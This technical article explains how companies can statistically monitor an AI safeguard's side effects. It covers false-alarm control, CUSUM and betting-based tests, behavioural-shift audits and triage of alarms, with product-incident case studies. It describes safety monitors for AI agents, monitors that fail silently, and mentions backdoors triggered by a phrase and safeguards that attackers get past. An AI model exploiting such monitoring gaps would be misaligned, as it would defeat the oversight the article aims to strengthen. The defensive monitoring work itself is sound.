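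*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that outsiders can use because it needs only the model's replies. The researchers generate random prompts and keep the ones that produce the most extreme behaviour. They then create variations on those prompts and repeat the selection. If they keep the top tenth each time, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

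Researchers have estimated how often models write extremely long replies using as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts were artificial strings of text, and they warn that the results don't show how common the behaviour is in deployment. An outsider could use the method to check whether a model had become more prone to a behaviour, but not to estimate how many users would encounter it.

### What a credible report should state

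Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents for advanced AI models and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both cases and observations. Even when the numbers are exact, the units can be confusing. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 counted four problematic prompts out of 328, but the model had answered each prompt five times, so readers can't tell what share of the replies were harmful, which is what matters to users.

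A company that reports on a safeguard's effects should state at least:

- what it counted as a case, and whether the rate is per turn, conversation or user;
- the number of cases, turns and users on each side, and the dates they cover;
- the estimated change, with a confidence interval that allows for clustering and for ordinary variation between weeks;
- the smallest change that the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting, which is about 2.8 standard errors;
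- the tolerance, the reason for it, and whether the company chose it before seeing the results;
- which groups of users it examined separately, and how much data it had on each;
- for behaviours it never saw, the upper limit on the rate and the evidence that its audit would have found them.

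## How can traffic be checked every day without false alarms piling up?

So far, each test has covered one behaviour once, but in practice a company checks many behaviours every day. If it tests 20 behaviours daily at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it will get 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a day on average. If the tests are independent, about 64% of days will have at least one. After a few weeks, the people on call will probably ignore alarms, including the real ones.

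False alarms increase with both how often the company checks and how many behaviours it checks, and these two causes have different remedies.

### Looking again and again

If the company tests only one behaviour at the 5% level, using each day's new traffic, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Retesting the accumulated traffic each day lowers that chance, because successive tests share most of their data. But the chance is still about 19% after 10 equally spaced tests and 32% after 50, and it approaches 100% if the company keeps testing indefinitely.

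In a simulation by glide, an assistant hallucinated in a steady 28% of conversations, and the team wanted an alarm if the rate passed 30%. Checking a new confidence interval every week produced four false alarms in 50 weeks.

More frequent checks raise more false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) studied how to detect changes in an AI grader by having it repeatedly rescore 200 replies that people had already labelled. Li tested what the paper calls the industry's default method, which compares a rolling average with the baseline after every new score. This method raised an alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another when the grader had not changed. In 16 of the 60 runs on the first dataset where the grader did change, the alarm came before the change.

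### Control charts

Engineers faced this problem in factories a century ago. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the first methods to Walter Shewhart and E. S. Page, who worked on industrial quality control. A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations on either side of the normal level. Engineers judge such a chart by its average run length, the average number of measurements before a false alarm.

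For normally distributed data, three-standard-deviation limits give a false alarm once every 370 or so measurements on average, compared with once every 20 for a test at the 5% level. A company that measures 20 behaviours once a day would get a false alarm about every 18 days instead of every day.

A Shewhart chart uses only the latest measurement, so it is slow to detect small changes. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence over time. A common version works like this:

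1. Each day, take the number of standard deviations by which the rate exceeds its baseline and subtract 0.5.
2. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
3. Raise an alarm when the total passes 5.
4. Run a second total in the same way to catch falls.

If nothing has changed, the total loses 0.5 a day on average and keeps returning to zero. If the rate rises by one standard deviation, the total gains 0.5 a day and reaches 5 in about ten days. JMP, a maker of statistics software, gives these average run lengths for the two charts:

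| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |

CUSUM has fewer false alarms here and detects a half-standard-deviation shift four times as fast. CUSUM is the better choice of the two because a safeguard's side effects are likely to be small and lasting. As with a fitted baseline, the standard deviation has to include ordinary day-to-day variation, and autocorrelation causes extra false alarms.

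### Watching many behaviours

The simplest correction for running many tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 behaviours, a 5% level becomes 0.25% per test, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. To keep the chance at 5% for a whole year, the company would have to divide by 20 × 365 = 7,300. A change would then have to be about 4.5 standard errors from zero to raise an alarm, instead of the uncorrected 1.96, and each daily test would need about 3.6 times as much data for the same power.

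Watching fewer behaviours would also reduce false alarms, but it could miss a real problem. Li simulated a fall in quality that affected only one topic and one aspect of the replies. Separate tests for each topic could detect the fall, but a monitor that pooled all topics never did, even when the stronger of two graders checked 30% of replies.

A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for one day's tests. The company sorts its 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with limits of 0.25%, 0.5%, 0.75% and so on. It finds the last p-value within its limit and reports a change in that behaviour and all those before it. If the three smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.7%, and the rest are above their limits, the company reports three changes. With Bonferroni, it would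 report only the first.

This procedure needs all the p-values at once, but a monitor produces new ones every day. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods for a continuing stream of tests. One option is to divide a fixed error allowance among the tests. For example, a 5% allowance could give 2.5% to the first test, 1.25% to the second and half as much each time after that. The tenth test then gets a level of only 0.005%, so later changes become almost impossible to detect. "Alpha-investing" methods restore some of the allowance whenever a test finds a change, so testing can continue indefinitely as long as tests keep finding changes.

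Most guarantees of this kind assume independent tests. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends them, for two popular methods, to tests that are positively related to nearby tests in the stream. This assumption is more realistic for traffic, because today's refusal rate resembles yesterday's.

These methods have another weakness when used to monitor a safeguard. A new blocking classifier is meant to raise refusals of dangerous requests, so tests of its intended effect will keep finding a real change. If there were nine such discoveries and one false alarm about a side effect, the false discovery rate would still be only 10%. The company should test the intended effect separately, so that these expected discoveries don't allow more false alarms elsewhere.

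Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, identify a conflict between two ways of measuring false alarms, average run length and false discovery rate. Any monitor with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing changes. If the company writes its report at that moment, every change in the report is false. Such a monitor therefore cannot guarantee a low false discovery rate at every time the company might choose to stop.

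Their solution is to let the permitted error grow with the expected monitoring time. For example, a company might accept a false discovery rate of 10% in a report it expects to write within 100 days. It would then set the limit at 0.1% per day of monitoring. This limit also guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days before the first false alarm if nothing changes.

### Betting against "no change"

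Anytime-valid tests remain valid however often the company checks the results, even if it stops as soon as a result looks interesting. The easiest way to understand them is to imagine someone betting that the safeguard has changed the model's behaviour, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't.

Suppose the baseline refusal rate is 1%, and the bettor starts with $1 and bets that the rate is now 2%. After each reply, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability of that outcome at 2%, divided by its probability at 1%:

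- a refusal multiplies it by 0.02 / 0.01 = 2;
- any other reply multiplies it by 0.98 / 0.99, or about 0.99.

If the refusal rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 / 0.99) = 1, so the bettor can't expect to make a profit. After 1,000 replies, the wealth depends on the number of refusals:

| Refusals in 1,000 replies | Wealth |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2¹⁰ × (0.98 / 0.99)⁹⁹⁰ ≈ $0.04 |
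| 15 | 2¹⁵ × (0.98 / 0.99)⁹⁸⁵ ≈ $1.50 |
| 20 | 2²⁰ × (0.98 / 0.99)⁹⁸⁰ ≈ $50 |

The company raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is $20 for a 5% level. By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. To see why, suppose many bettors each start with $1 and stop if they reach $20. The bets are fair, so their average final wealth can't exceed $1. If more than one in 20 reached $20, the average would be above $1.

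Because the guarantee covers every moment at once, the company can check after each reply, but it needs stronger evidence to report a change. An ordinary one-sided test, run once after 1,000 replies, would report a change at 16 refusals, while the bettor needs 19.

The bettor also has to bet on roughly the right change. Someone betting on 2% will lose money over time if the true rate is below about 1.44%, so a rise from 1% to 1.2% would probably never trigger an alarm. To avoid this, the bettor can divide the initial dollar among several bets, such as 1.1%, 1.5% and 2%, or choose each bet using the replies seen so far. Both methods preserve the guarantee, as long as the bettor chooses each bet without using the reply it is on. Statisticians call the resulting record of wealth an e-process.

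With 20 behaviours, the company can run a separate e-process for each one and apply Bonferroni's correction by raising the threshold from $20 to $400. If refusals have really doubled to 2%, this increases the typical wait from about 770 replies to about 1,530.

CUSUM is closely related to an e-process. In its general form, it tracks the logarithm of the wealth of a bettor who is topped up to $1 whenever they fall below it. The top-ups matter if the change could come at any time. Without them, 10,000 ordinary replies would reduce the bettor's wealth to almost nothing, and it would then take about 8,000 replies at the higher rate to get back to $1.

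The top-ups also weaken the guarantee. A threshold of $20 would guarantee only that false alarms are at least 20 replies apart on average, so CUSUM needs a much higher threshold. A company knows when it launched its safeguard, so it can start an e-process at the launch. It can use CUSUM to watch for faults that could appear on any day.

### An auditing test for language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used betting to check whether a model's behaviour had changed. Their test, presented at the ICLR 2025 conference, gives each prompt to the original model and to the current one. A scoring function rates both replies from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity. A small neural network, φ, which has learned from earlier batches how the two sets of scores differ, places the bet. For each prompt, wealth is multiplied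 by

[1 + φ(original model's score) − φ(current model's score)] / e^ε

Here ε is the tolerance. If the two models' scores have the same distribution, the two φ terms cancel out on average. Dividing by e^ε reduces the payoff of each bet, so a difference no larger than ε yields no expected profit. The test measures this difference as the largest average gap in φ that a network of the same kind could produce. That makes ε hard to interpret, so the researchers set it by measuring the effect of changes they considered harmless.

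They first tried a tolerance of zero on three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B. They removed each model's safety training by training it on harmful replies, and saved ten versions of each along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, the detection rate was almost 80% even for the versions closest to the original. The test needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more.

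Comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds, gave a false positive rate below 5% for all three models. In one set of 72 runs, the betting test raised one false alarm, while a standard test repeated after every batch raised four. These counts are too small to show much of a difference, so the mathematical guarantee is the stronger reason to trust the betting test.

In the first case study, the researchers imagined a regulator checking whether training on unrelated tasks had made Llama 3 more toxic. They trained five versions, each on a different group of tasks, and all five became more toxic. The most toxic version, which had learned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was worse than one deliberately trained to refuse less.

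The strictest tolerance, 0.0038, was the difference caused by changing Llama 3's sampling settings. At low tolerances like this, the test detected all five versions every time, using up to 4,000 prompts. Detection became less likely as the tolerance approached a version's actual distance from the original. For one version, 3 of 24 tests raised an alarm at a tolerance that should have covered the difference. With a true error rate of 5%, three or more false alarms would occur about 12% of the time, so this could easily be chance.

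In the second case study, a developer wanted to know whether a model's translations had changed more than adding a few examples to the prompt would change them. Adding examples raised Llama 3 8B's average score on a standard measure of translation quality from 0.168 to 0.177, and the researchers set the tolerance at this difference. They then replaced the model with Aya-23-8B, which scored 0.297. The test detected the switch in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

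With larger models, the same rule gave a much looser tolerance. Adding examples to the prompt raised Llama 3 70B's score from 0.079 to 0.121, so when the researchers switched to Aya-23-35B, which scored 0.123, the test did not flag the switch in 600 prompts. The test worked as designed, but it missed a difference of more than 50% in translation quality. Basing the tolerance on the effect of a prompt change is therefore risky, because that effect may matter a great deal to users.

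These models are all old and small by the standards of late 2026, so the detection rates may not apply to current systems. The guarantee against false alarms doesn't depend on the model. Richter and colleagues warn that the test isn't designed to find changes confined to rare situations, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase triggers. The test could also miss a safeguard that affects only questions about toxicology, unless the prompts include enough such questions.

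### Why the guarantee is weaker on organic traffic

The auditing test gives both models the same prompts. In a before-and-after comparison of organic traffic, users write different prompts in each period, so a change in the mix of prompts can increase the bettor's wealth enough to raise an alarm even if the safeguard did nothing. The test would have correctly detected a change in traffic, but for the company it would be a false alarm because the safeguard didn't cause the change.

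A fitted baseline causes a similar problem. Suppose the company estimates that refusals would have been 1% without the safeguard, but the correct figure is 1.1%. The null hypothesis is then false even if the safeguard has no effect. A bettor who learns to bet on 1.1% will typically reach $20 after about 61,000 replies, which is six days if the company grades 10,000 a day. Ville's inequality doesn't limit the risk of this false alarm, because odds based on the wrong baseline aren't fair.

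The bets also have to be fair given everything that has happened so far. If refusals to one user tend to cluster, one refusal makes another more likely, and the bettor can profit even though the overall rate is 1%. Correlation between days has the same effect.

To reduce these problems, a company can test whether refusals exceed 1.2% instead of 1%, so that the tolerance covers errors in the baseline and changes too small to matter. It can also grade one random reply per user. The best option is to apply the test to a replay, where both sides have the same openings, or to a randomised holdout, where both sides have the same mix of users.

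Another approach is to use a test that ignores the overall level. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for credit risk models that takes each month's number of defaults as given, so a general rise or fall in defaults doesn't affect it. A similar test for a safeguard could take the number of refusals as given and check whether they had moved from one kind of request to another. This could reveal that a classifier had started blocking homework, even if the company had misjudged the overall refusal rate. The test would miss a safeguard that raised refusals equally for every kind of request, and the company would still need to reweight the data if the mix of requests had changed.

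### Adding human labels as traffic arrives

The refusal example also assumed a perfect grader. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), by Podkopaev and Ramdas, introduced a monitor that can be checked continuously and ignores changes in the data that don't make a model's performance much worse. The monitor needs correct labels, which are expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, reduced the cost with prediction-powered inference, which uses a few human labels to correct many machine labels.

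At each step, the monitor updates its estimate of the average error rate since monitoring began, along with a lower limit for that average that is valid at all times. It raises an alarm when this lower limit exceeds the upper limit for the original error rate plus a tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level set in advance, however bad the machine labels are. The method allows for sampling error in the original rate, but not for a trend that would have continued without the safeguard.

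The researchers tested the monitor on a small model that answered multiple-choice questions, with one correct label and 15 machine labels at each step. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 using the correct labels alone. Better graders led to earlier alarms, at about step 509 with the weakest and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Even with these delays, the false-alarm probability could be as high as 25%, and a stricter level would have made the delays longer.

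Averaging over the whole period makes the monitor slow to detect a change that comes late. In glide's second simulation, the hallucination rate stayed at 28% for about 15 weeks and then began to climb. The true rate passed the 30% limit in week 18, but even with a confidence level of only 70%, the alarm came only in week 38, when the true rate was about 55%. The company should start the average on the day the safeguard launches, so that older data doesn't dilute the safeguard's effect.

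### Calibrating on quiet periods

A company can also set its alarm threshold by running the whole monitor on past periods with no known change, counting the false alarms, and raising the threshold until they are rare enough. This method accounts for autocorrelation, clusters of refusals from the same user and other features of real traffic that a formula might leave out. If the company counts a period as a false alarm when any of the 20 behaviours raises an alarm, the method also accounts for correlations between behaviours, so the company doesn't need a Bonferroni correction.

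Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used this idea to catch unsafe or incorrect text while a model was still writing it. They chose the most sensitive threshold that satisfied

(false alarms in the calibration set + 1) / (size of the calibration set + 1) ≤ target rate

In one study, a simple threshold controlled false alarms about as well as more complex betting methods, and usually raised correct alarms earlier. The researchers could calibrate it on many separate labelled conversations, but for traffic as a whole, each quiet week counts as only one example. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% a week, the calibration formula requires at least 19 quiet weeks, even if none contains an alarm. GPT-5's successor arrived after only about 14 weeks, too soon to collect that many.

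Li's comparison also shows that calibrating a detector to limit false alarms can make it miss real changes. Li set the threshold of Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, using 60 runs in which the grader hadn't changed. Page–Hinkley then raised false alarms in 8% of new runs on one dataset and 3% on the other, within the 10% target. But when a newer grader model scored replies slightly more generously, it detected the change in only 8% of runs on the first dataset and 40% on the second. An e-process, which needed no calibration runs, detected it in 97% and 83%, with false alarms in 3% on both datasets. However, the e-process benefited from an exactly known baseline, because the grader kept rescoring the same 200 replies, and organic traffic has no such baseline.

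If the company uses a holdout, it can create its own quiet periods, as often as it likes, by randomly splitting users who all have the same system and running the monitor on the two halves. These splits can't calibrate a before-and-after comparison, because news and holidays affect both halves equally.

### What fewer false alarms cost

Any method that raises fewer false alarms will take longer to detect a real change. Halme and Koivunen give the best possible trade-off when false alarms are rare:

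average delay ≈ log(average run length) / I

Here I measures how much evidence each reply provides, on average, once the change has happened. For a refusal rate that rises from p to q,

I = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q) / (1 − p)]

With a baseline of 1%, the formula gives these delays:

| Average replies between false alarms | Delay if refusals rise to 2% | Delay if they rise to 1.1% |
|---|---|---|
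| 10 million | 4,100 replies | 330,000 replies |
| 100 million | 4,700 replies | 377,000 replies |
| 1 billion | 5,300 replies | 424,000 replies |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer lengthens the delay by only 29%, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the run length. The size of the change matters far more. A rise to 1.1% takes about 80 times as long to detect as a rise to 2%, and it causes more extra refusals before the alarm (about 377 instead of 47 in the middle row). These figures assume that the company grades every reply and has tuned the monitor to the right change. If it grades one reply in 100, the delays and the extra refusals will be 100 times larger.

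The company could divide its 5% chance of a false alarm unevenly, allowing 2% for instructions on suicide and splitting the remaining 3% among the other 19 behaviours. A better grader can also shorten the delay without adding false alarms. When Schirmer and colleagues monitored a small model's solutions to maths problems, a dedicated checking model caught over 90% of the wrong answers at a false-alarm rate of about 30%. At the same rate, a signal based on the model's own confidence in each word, which needs no separate checking model, caught about half.

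## When an alarm goes off, how is a real change told from a false one?

An alarm means a measured rate has changed more than it usually does by chance. The safeguard may have caused the change, but so could a broken log, a new mix of requests or another team's release. It makes sense to start with quick checks that could make the others unnecessary, and to finish with those that require people to read conversations or wait for new data.

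### Check the logs and the grader

If the log or the grader is faulty, every later check will use bad numbers. The team can look for missing or duplicated records, confirm that nobody has changed the grader's version or prompt, and run the grader again on a stored set of replies. If the new labels differ from the old ones by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader has changed and the alarm is weak evidence of a change in the model.

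Monitors break more often than one might expect. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* reports ten silent failures of its own monitor. For about two months, an automated test added about three made-up failures a day to the production records. On another occasion, the monitor read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete report and flagged it as breaking off mid-word. Anyone who started by asking why the AI system had deteriorated would have been investigating a change that never happened.

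### Check the traffic and the other releases

The next check is for mix shift, which is quick if the company already sorts requests into kinds and can reweight its baseline. But the categories may miss changes in how people use the product. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that its programming tool, Codex, had got worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that sessions were about as long as before, but people were connecting more outside tools. More sessions also reached the point where the model must summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, and OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance falls each time this happens.

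The team should then list everything else that changed around the same time, including prompts, routing, hardware and experiments, and compare the dates and affected users with those in the alarm. A safeguard that runs only in the chat app can't directly explain a rise among developers who use the model through their own software. When complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August 2025, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a routine change made that day to how requests were shared among its servers. The change had sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a product on or off, to reduce the number of possible causes.

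### Run the same prompts on the old and new systems

If the alarm survives, the team can run a fixed set of prompts through the system with and without the safeguard, on the same day and with the same grader. The input is constant, so users can't have caused any difference. The prompts should include the kind of request behind the alarm. If the company also stored results from before the launch, it can narrow down the cause further:

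| Old system today, compared with its stored results | New system today, compared with the old one | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | The safeguard |
| Different | Same | Something both systems share, such as the grader, the hardware or another release |
| Same | Same | The traffic, chance, or a problem the prompts don't cover |
| Different | Different | More than one cause |

These comparisons work only if the safeguard is the only difference between the old and new systems. Each comparison also needs enough prompts to distinguish a real difference from random variation.

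OpenAI tested every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards, two months of prompt changes, and the effect of turning on web search. None of these explained the complaints. Tibo reported several smaller faults, such as a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but no single large cause.

That did not prove that nothing else had gone wrong. Since 1 October, Codex had been removing settings that some users' programs needed to find fast maths libraries. When OpenAI fixed this in January 2026, its release notes acknowledged slowdowns of more than tenfold. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by Fitch, the user who traced the fault, explains that the removal happened before any logging began and affected only certain set-ups, so a test on a standard machine would probably have passed. The cause was an ordinary software security measure, not an AI safeguard,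 but the way it went wrong is relevant. The note on OpenAI's *fix* says that the company had added the measure because it seemed prudent, not in response to a known problem.

### Very sensitive tests, and what they miss

Outsiders can't switch a safeguard off, but they can send the same prompt every hour and look for a change. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return. The log probabilities vary slightly even when the model is the same, partly because servers process many users' requests together. The researchers therefore collect two batches of responses and calculate

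distance = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

where a₁ is the first token's average log probability in one batch and b₁ its average in the other, and so on for all n tokens. To find out how large a distance chance would produce, they shuffle the responses between the batches many times.

On small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

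The researchers then watched 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve models, every hour for more than four months. They compared adjacent 24-hour periods and reported a change only if the distance was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they couldn't share details. The strict threshold makes it unlikely that chance produced many of the 37, but nobody outside the providers knows what changed or why.

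Most services don't return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes using only the text of the reply. They set the model's temperature to zero, which should make it always choose the most likely token, and look for short prompts that still produce more than one answer. The two most likely tokens for these prompts are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change to the model can make it choose the same one every time.

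If an unchanged model gives each of two answers half the time, three replies to one prompt will all match 25% of the time by chance, but this will happen for five prompts at once only about once in 1,000 checks. One study used five prompts, with three replies to each, once a day. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

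In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) use a larger fixed set of prompts and add up the evidence over time. In December 2025 their monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check in November had raised an alarm, so a user would have learned very little from one more.

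None of these methods can show whether a change matters to users. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial difference in how the provider converted tokens back into text. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI found that its software had started adding two extra line breaks to requests. A sensitive test might well have raised an alarm over them, but OpenAI concluded that they did not affect performance.

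The tests can also miss an important change. A classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons should not react to a prompt containing only the letter "x", so it could start blocking thousands of homework questions without changing the test result. A company investigating its own safeguard needs prompts similar to the requests that set off the alarm, and a grader to judge the replies.

### Read a blinded sample

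If the system does behave differently, people have to read some replies to find out whether users are worse off. A colleague draws conversations from before and after the launch, matches them by kind of request, removes dates and model names, and shuffles them. The readers judge whether each reply did what the user asked, and only afterwards learn which period it came from. If they knew the period beforehand, readers who expected needless refusals would probably find some. Readers may still be able to tell the period if the safeguard leaves a recognisable mark, such as a helpline number at the end of a reply.

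A sample of 50 or 100 replies is often enough to see what kind of thing has changed and whether the grader is labelling it correctly, but it is usually too small to measure the change. Reliably detecting a rise in partial refusals from 8% to 16%, for example, would take more than 250 replies from each period.

Conversations that users report can help here, because privacy rules usually restrict them less than other conversations. OpenAI improved Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Engineers can use these reports, like other complaints, to help explain a problem, but not to measure how common it is.

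### Confirm the change on fresh data

The data that set off an alarm make the change look larger than it is, because only extreme values trigger the alarm. Suppose the true rate has risen by one standard deviation and the monitor raises an alarm at three. Any single day that sets off the alarm will make the rise look at least three times its true size.

After an alarm, the team should choose a new period, decide what result would confirm the change, and test only that behaviour, once. With three-standard-deviation limits on 20 behaviours, false alarms come about every 18 days. If the team tests only for a change in the same direction, at the 5% level, about one false alarm in 20 will be confirmed, or roughly one a year. This assumes that the new data are independent of the old. A news story that caused the alarm can also cause the confirmation if it is still running a week later.

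### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Even real changes can look like noise when several of them affect different users at different times. For about six weeks in spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code was getting worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

| Change | In effect | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default |
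| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions resumed after more than an hour idle |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Users of three models |

None of the three changes was a safeguard, so the incident isn't evidence of what safeguards do to users. But a safeguard's side effects could be just as hard to recognise. The first two changes were in effect together for 12 days, and the third began less than a week after the second ended. Users could have run into all the problems or none, depending on when and how they used the tool. Anthropic started looking into the complaints in early March but found them hard to separate from the normal variation in feedback. At first, neither its tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems.

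Anthropic made the first change deliberately, having found that the new default made the model slightly worse but much faster, and it told users about the change. The second was a mistake that got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of testing, and staff use. Staff had trouble reproducing the bug, partly because an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

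The prompt line had passed Anthropic's tests too. Anthropic found the 3% drop on a later test only when it removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. The drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how many tests it ran or how many questions they contained, so the drop could be due to chance, although finding it in two models makes that less likely. Removing the line was easy, so Anthropic didn't need to be certain.

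Detailed session records gave clearer evidence than users' complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit of 6,852 session files by a user, Stella Laurenzo. She found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it towards editing straight away. A company can track this kind of measure without waiting for complaints. InfoQ also notes that some users felt "gaslit" because Anthropic's first response had implied that nothing was wrong.

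Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, to keep checking what each line does, and to limit changes meant for one model to that model. Any change that might make the model less capable will be released gradually, after a waiting period and wider testing. Gradual release should also help trace a change in behaviour to its cause, since some users stay on the old version for comparison.

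### Dismiss, watch, narrow or roll back

After the checks, the team has four main options:

- **Dismiss the alarm** if a specific fault or shift in traffic accounts for the whole change. The team should record the explanation and repair the monitor if it was at fault.
- **Watch** if the evidence is inconclusive and any harm is probably small. This needs a date for the next decision and a level at which the team will act, or an unexplained rise can continue for months.
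- **Narrow the safeguard** if it is catching an identifiable group of harmless requests, as Anthropic did when it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August.
- **Roll back** if the harm is serious and the team can't quickly fix the safeguard, or if reversing the change would cost little.

A company doesn't always have to find the cause of an alarm before rolling back a change. In September 2025, Anthropic could not reproduce one of its infrastructure bugs on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change on that model as a precaution. Switching a safeguard off entirely also removes its protection, so returning to the previous version is often better.

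How long to wait before acting depends on which way the safeguard has failed. Suppose an alarm has a 20% chance of being real, and the team needs three days to find out. If the alarm is for blocking too much, waiting risks three more days of needless refusals. These can harm users, especially someone who needs medical information, but many users can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Loosening the safeguard at once would probably be a mistake, because there is an 80% chance that it would weaken protection for no reason. A team might still act early if the refusals are very common or affect people in danger.

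If the alarm suggests that the safeguard has stopped working, waiting by mistake does more harm than acting by mistake. Restoring an earlier version or blocking more requests for three days causes some extra refusals if the alarm is false. If it is real, waiting three days lets attackers use the gap and tell others about it, and the company can't take back dangerous information once the model has given it out. A 20% chance that the alarm is real is easily enough to justify acting first and investigating afterwards.

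A safeguard that has stopped working is less likely to draw complaints, because the people who get past it have what they wanted. It may also flag a smaller share of requests, which can look like an improvement. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* describes several checks that gave reassuring results when they were broken. One reported that an audit log was "ok" after someone had deleted the whole log. Another, which scanned for leaked passwords and similar secrets, gave the same "no leaks" message whether it had found nothing or had failed to run. A company can catch this kind of failure by regularly sending requests that the safeguard should block and raising an alarm if any get through.

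### When about half the alarms are false

People stop responding to a monitor that is often wrong. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) examined 510 alarms from three safety monitors for AI agents, in four combinations of monitor and test set. Of these alarms, 239 were false, meaning that safe behaviour triggered them. The share of false alarms ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% across the four combinations.

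Each of these alarms was about a single run of an agent on a benchmark, not a change in behaviour over time. In the terms used here they are false positives, and their frequency doesn't indicate how often a traffic monitor will be wrong. The share of alarms that are false would also differ in real use, where unsafe runs are much rarer. If one run in 1,000 were unsafe and a monitor wrongly flagged 10% of safe runs, more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

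True and false alarms received similar scores, so raising the threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. When Yan and colleagues used the monitors' scores to pick the 27 alarms most likely to be false, only 12 were false, about as many as random selection would give. They then trained a ranking model using the unlabelled alarms and, for each combination, 40 runs known to be safe. About 23 of the model's top 27 were false alarms. The method ranks alarms for people to review and doesn't cancel any. Reviewing likely false alarms first clears them quickly but delays the genuine ones, so a company with too few reviewers may prefer to start with the alarms most likely to be genuine.

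A traffic monitor raises far fewer alarms, but its reviewers can stop trusting it in the same way. The company should record whether each alarm was real. If alarms about one behaviour almost never are, it should fix the grader or the baseline for that behaviour before reviewers learn to ignore those alarms.

### Set the rules before the alarm

A shadow period lets a company tune a monitor before its alarms count, but the people who built the monitor also decide when it is ready. The developers in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* limited their own discretion by writing down three conditions before they read the data from the shadow period:

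1. No recurring cause of false alarms remained unfixed.
2. The monitor had either caught a real failure or stayed quiet throughout.
3. Days without alarms cost almost nothing to run.

The monitor met all three, since the developers had already fixed its one recurring false alarm. They checked the switch before using it and found it wasn't connected. Without that check, the monitor would have stayed in shadow mode while everyone believed it was live.

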